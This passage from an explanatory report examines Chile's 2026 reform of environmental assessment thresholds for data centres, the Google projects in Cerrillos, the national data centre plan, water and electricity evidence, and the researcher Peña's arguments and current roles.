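Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental's *Comparación texto original y texto reformado del Reglamento* shows the old and new limits side by side, and Ministerio del Medio Ambiente's *Aprueba modificación al Decreto Supremo Nº 40, de 2012* (2026) gives the new limit legal force.

| Possible reason for an assessment | Before the reform | Since 21 January 2026 |
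|---|---|---|
| Storage of flammable substances | 80 tonnes or more | 1,000 tonnes or more |
| High-voltage power line | Over 23 kilovolts, any length | Over 23 kilovolts and longer than 2 km |
| Generators | Over 3 megawatts | Over 3 megawatts |

A company can therefore store over twelve times as much diesel before this rule applies. Two law firms' notes on the service's new guide to data centres give different figures. Carey's *SEA publishes new evaluation criterion applicable to data center projects* (2026) gives 1,000 tonnes, which matches the decree, while JDF's *New SEA Guideline* (2026) still gives 80,000 kilograms.

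The dates fit Peña's account less well. Ministers backed the reform unanimously on 6 June 2025 and President Gabriel Boric signed it that month, but it took effect only on publication in January 2026, two months after her interview. In October 2025 the service was still applying the old limit to a project by the company Ascenty (Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental, *Informe Consolidado de la Evaluación*, 2025). Any data centre that avoided assessment before 2026 must have done so for another reason. García Domínguez (2025), in *Los centros de datos como centros de conflictos*, cites a local activist who said that two early centres in Quilicura, on the edge of Santiago, one of which Google owned, never entered the assessment system.

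The term "full assessment" can also mislead. Chilean developers submit either a declaration, which gets a shorter review, or an impact study if the project would have significant effects. The Scala and Ascenty projects both involved declarations. According to government slides, *Reforma al Reglamento SEIA* (2025), the new limits would have exempted 87 of the 1,727 projects of all kinds submitted since 2019. All 87 were declarations. Most data centres that benefit from the reform will therefore probably avoid the shorter review, but their neighbours will still lose an official file they could read and challenge.

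The Ministerio del Medio Ambiente (2025) wanted to match the storage limit to health ministry rules on dangerous substances, a reason unrelated to data centres. Guerrero's *Modificación al Reglamento del SEIA* (2026), another law firm's note, adds that low-impact projects were crowding the system. But Guerrero also called the change to power lines favourable to data centres.

Backup generators may now matter most in determining whether a data centre needs an assessment. Large data centres can easily need more than three megawatts of backup power, and many would still need an assessment if officials treated the generators as a power station. The new guide leaves this to case-by-case analysis. It became mandatory for new projects after Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental's *Tiene presente la observancia del criterio de evaluación en el SEIA* (2026) appeared in the official gazette on 25 February.

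### Uruguay, Escazú and bargaining with companies

When a project is not assessed, residents may have to go to court for information about it. In Uruguay, a researcher sued the environment ministry for figures on how much water a planned Google data centre would use, and the ministry had to release them. The Escazú Agreement, a Latin American and Caribbean treaty, protects access to environmental information, public participation and access to justice. Chile had earlier reformed its assessment rules to strengthen participation in line with the treaty, but the 2026 decree reduced the number of projects those rules cover.

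Peña also found that communities and technology companies are not always opposed. Some communities see the arrival of a large company as a chance to raise local standards. This makes sense in an industrial district where older factories pollute with little scrutiny, because a famous company that advertises its environmental goals has more to lose from a public dispute.

Cerrillos, another district of Santiago, offers some support. Sebastián Lehuedé, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote that residents voted against a Google data centre in a local referendum in 2019, and that Google later announced a cooling system that would use less water. In February 2024 an environmental court partly upheld a challenge to the project's permit. That September, Google said it would drop the permitted version and start again with air cooling. The original project never went ahead, and its opponents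 seem to have won a better design.

### The government's and the industry's case

Boric's government wanted to attract the data centre industry and manage its growth. Carey's *Launch of the National Data Centers Plan 2024-2030* (2024) dates the plan to 5 December 2024 and lists its three aims: more investment and clearer rules, a decentralised, low-impact industry run on renewable energy, and stronger research. The plan's nine measures include a digital map of suitable sites, a guide to permits, training, and a committee with seats for communities.

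Investment was a large part of the appeal. The Ministerio de Ciencia's *National Data Centers Plan* counted 30 projects due by 2028, worth a possible 4.1 billion dollars. Installed capacity had risen from at most 35 megawatts in 2013 to 198, and the ministry expected the industry to triple in five years. It also cited an estimate that cloud computing supported 695,000 Chilean jobs in 2023. That figure is a poor guide to how many people a new data centre employs, because it covers firms that use cloud services, many of which could use servers abroad. Experts interviewed for El Dínamo's *La batalla por los data centers* (2026) expected the effect on employment to be limited.

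Peña attributed the same investment to generous terms. She told the news agency EFE, in remarks published by LatinAmerican Post, that data centre companies look for "cheap energy, water, and land" and that Latin American governments offer "some of the world's richest incentives". The industry considers Chile less welcoming. Basoalto, the head of its association, complained to the business newspaper DF (2025) that zoning rules limit where companies can build. Basoalto also pointed to low-consumption cooling systems and asked for faster investment in power transmission.

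The plan's main environmental promise is a clean production agreement, in which companies accept targets for water, energy and emissions. Companies that sign may well improve, but the agreement is voluntary, so the worst performers can stay out. In her book, Peña calls for binding rules.

The committee did give critics some influence. According to minutes from the Ministerio de Ciencia, the committee took up cooling and water first because civil society groups had asked it to. Marina Otero, a Harvard academic who helped draft the plan, described it in Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* (2026) as imperfect but among the most advanced of its kind. Alejandro Barros of the Universidad de Chile told the news agency IPS that the plan greatly improved coordination between public bodies. He worried that its fate would be left to the next government because Boric had presented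 it near the end of his term.

### What the evidence on water and power supports

Water use depends heavily on the cooling system. The ministry's figure for constant evaporative cooling is 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, but some Chilean centres have got it down to 0.2. If all 198 megawatts ran at full load, they would require about 8.6 million litres a day at the higher rate and about one million at the lower. As the industry argues, better cooling can remove most of the water use on site, although it can require more electricity.

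The figures activists cite are often upper limits. According to Lehuedé, the Cerrillos project would have used 169 litres a second, which is 14.6 million litres a day. That is more than the whole country's data centre capacity would need by the estimate above, so it was probably the most the centre could draw, not its expected average. Residents still had good reason to object, because a company with the right to take that much water during a long drought might one day do so.

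Cooling is also only part of a data centre's water footprint. García Domínguez cites an estimate of 7,000 litres per megawatt-hour and takes from Peña's book that about a quarter of the water is used at the data centre itself. That quarter is 1.75 litres per kilowatt-hour, very close to the ministry's figure for evaporative cooling. Most of the rest goes into generating electricity, and Cornejo Silva reports Peña's complaint that companies leave it out of their figures. The estimate will not fit every country, however. Solar panels and wind turbines use very little water, so a data centre that really ran on them would have a much smaller footprint than Peña's average implies.

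García Domínguez calls data centres a new form of extractivism, a term that usually refers to exporting raw materials. He admits that the fit is imperfect, since the centres export data rather than water. The fit also depends on the customers, because a centre that serves Chilean banks and hospitals keeps more of the benefit in Chile than one that handles searches from California.

The evidence on electricity is clearer, partly because both sides accept it. El Dínamo reported in November 2026 that water stress and saturated substations in Santiago had already delayed six projects. This supports the view that the capital's grid has little spare capacity, but it doesn't show that data centres have caused shortages for households. Experts advised building in the north or south, much as the plan had proposed.

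### What changed in Chile during 2026

The new diesel limit came into force in January, under Boric, and José Antonio Kast's government took over in March. By August, 37 data centres were operating and 15 projects were in development, according to Semanario Local (2026). The planned sites were also getting larger. *Data centers en Chile* (Montano, 2026) described projects of up to 100 megawatts. In September a renewable energy developer asked to connect a 500-megawatt complex to the grid (TransMedia, *Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional de Chile recibe solicitudes de construcción de nuevos datacenters*, 2026). If built, it would have two and a half times the capacity of all the centres the ministry had counted for its plan.

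In October the assessment service decided that Google could build a new data centre in Cerrillos without an environmental impact assessment, according to *Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental autoriza la construcción de un nuevo centro* (Godoy, 2026). The project that Google dropped in 2024 had gone through the assessment system and received a permit in February 2020, as *Sentencia R 271 2020* (2024) records. Peña had warned about this sort of outcome. However, it is unconfirmed whether the higher diesel limit was the reason for the new decision, and a redesigned centre might do less harm than the one officials assessed.

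In November, Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, and Jorge Alessandri of the Chamber of Deputies announced a permanent working group to speed up investment and reduce bureaucracy, CNN Chile reported in *Ministra Lincolao y Jorge Alessandri anuncian creación de mesa permanente* (2026). Some local authorities, however, want more scrutiny. Puente Alto, in the south of greater Santiago, was demanding an impact study for a data centre in Bajos de Mena, according to Lavín's opinion piece *Los errores del diputado Karlezi sobre el proyecto de IA* (2026), which also disputes a deputy's promises of jobs and revenue.

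### Her present roles

Peña's most recent profiles describe her as an independent researcher, consultant and author, and as the founder of the Institute. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's European Union office, she consults on issues involving both technology and social justice, and according to her Mozilla Festival profile, she researches the environmental effects of digital technology. The clients for her climate work are unconfirmed. Her role at the Institute in late 2026 is also unconfirmed, because the profile that calls her its coordinator is undated and the last firmly dated activity is the launch of DataCenterBoom! in December 2025. Mozilla calls her a "2025 Fellow", which suggests that the fellowship has ended, but neither an end date nor an extension is confirmed.
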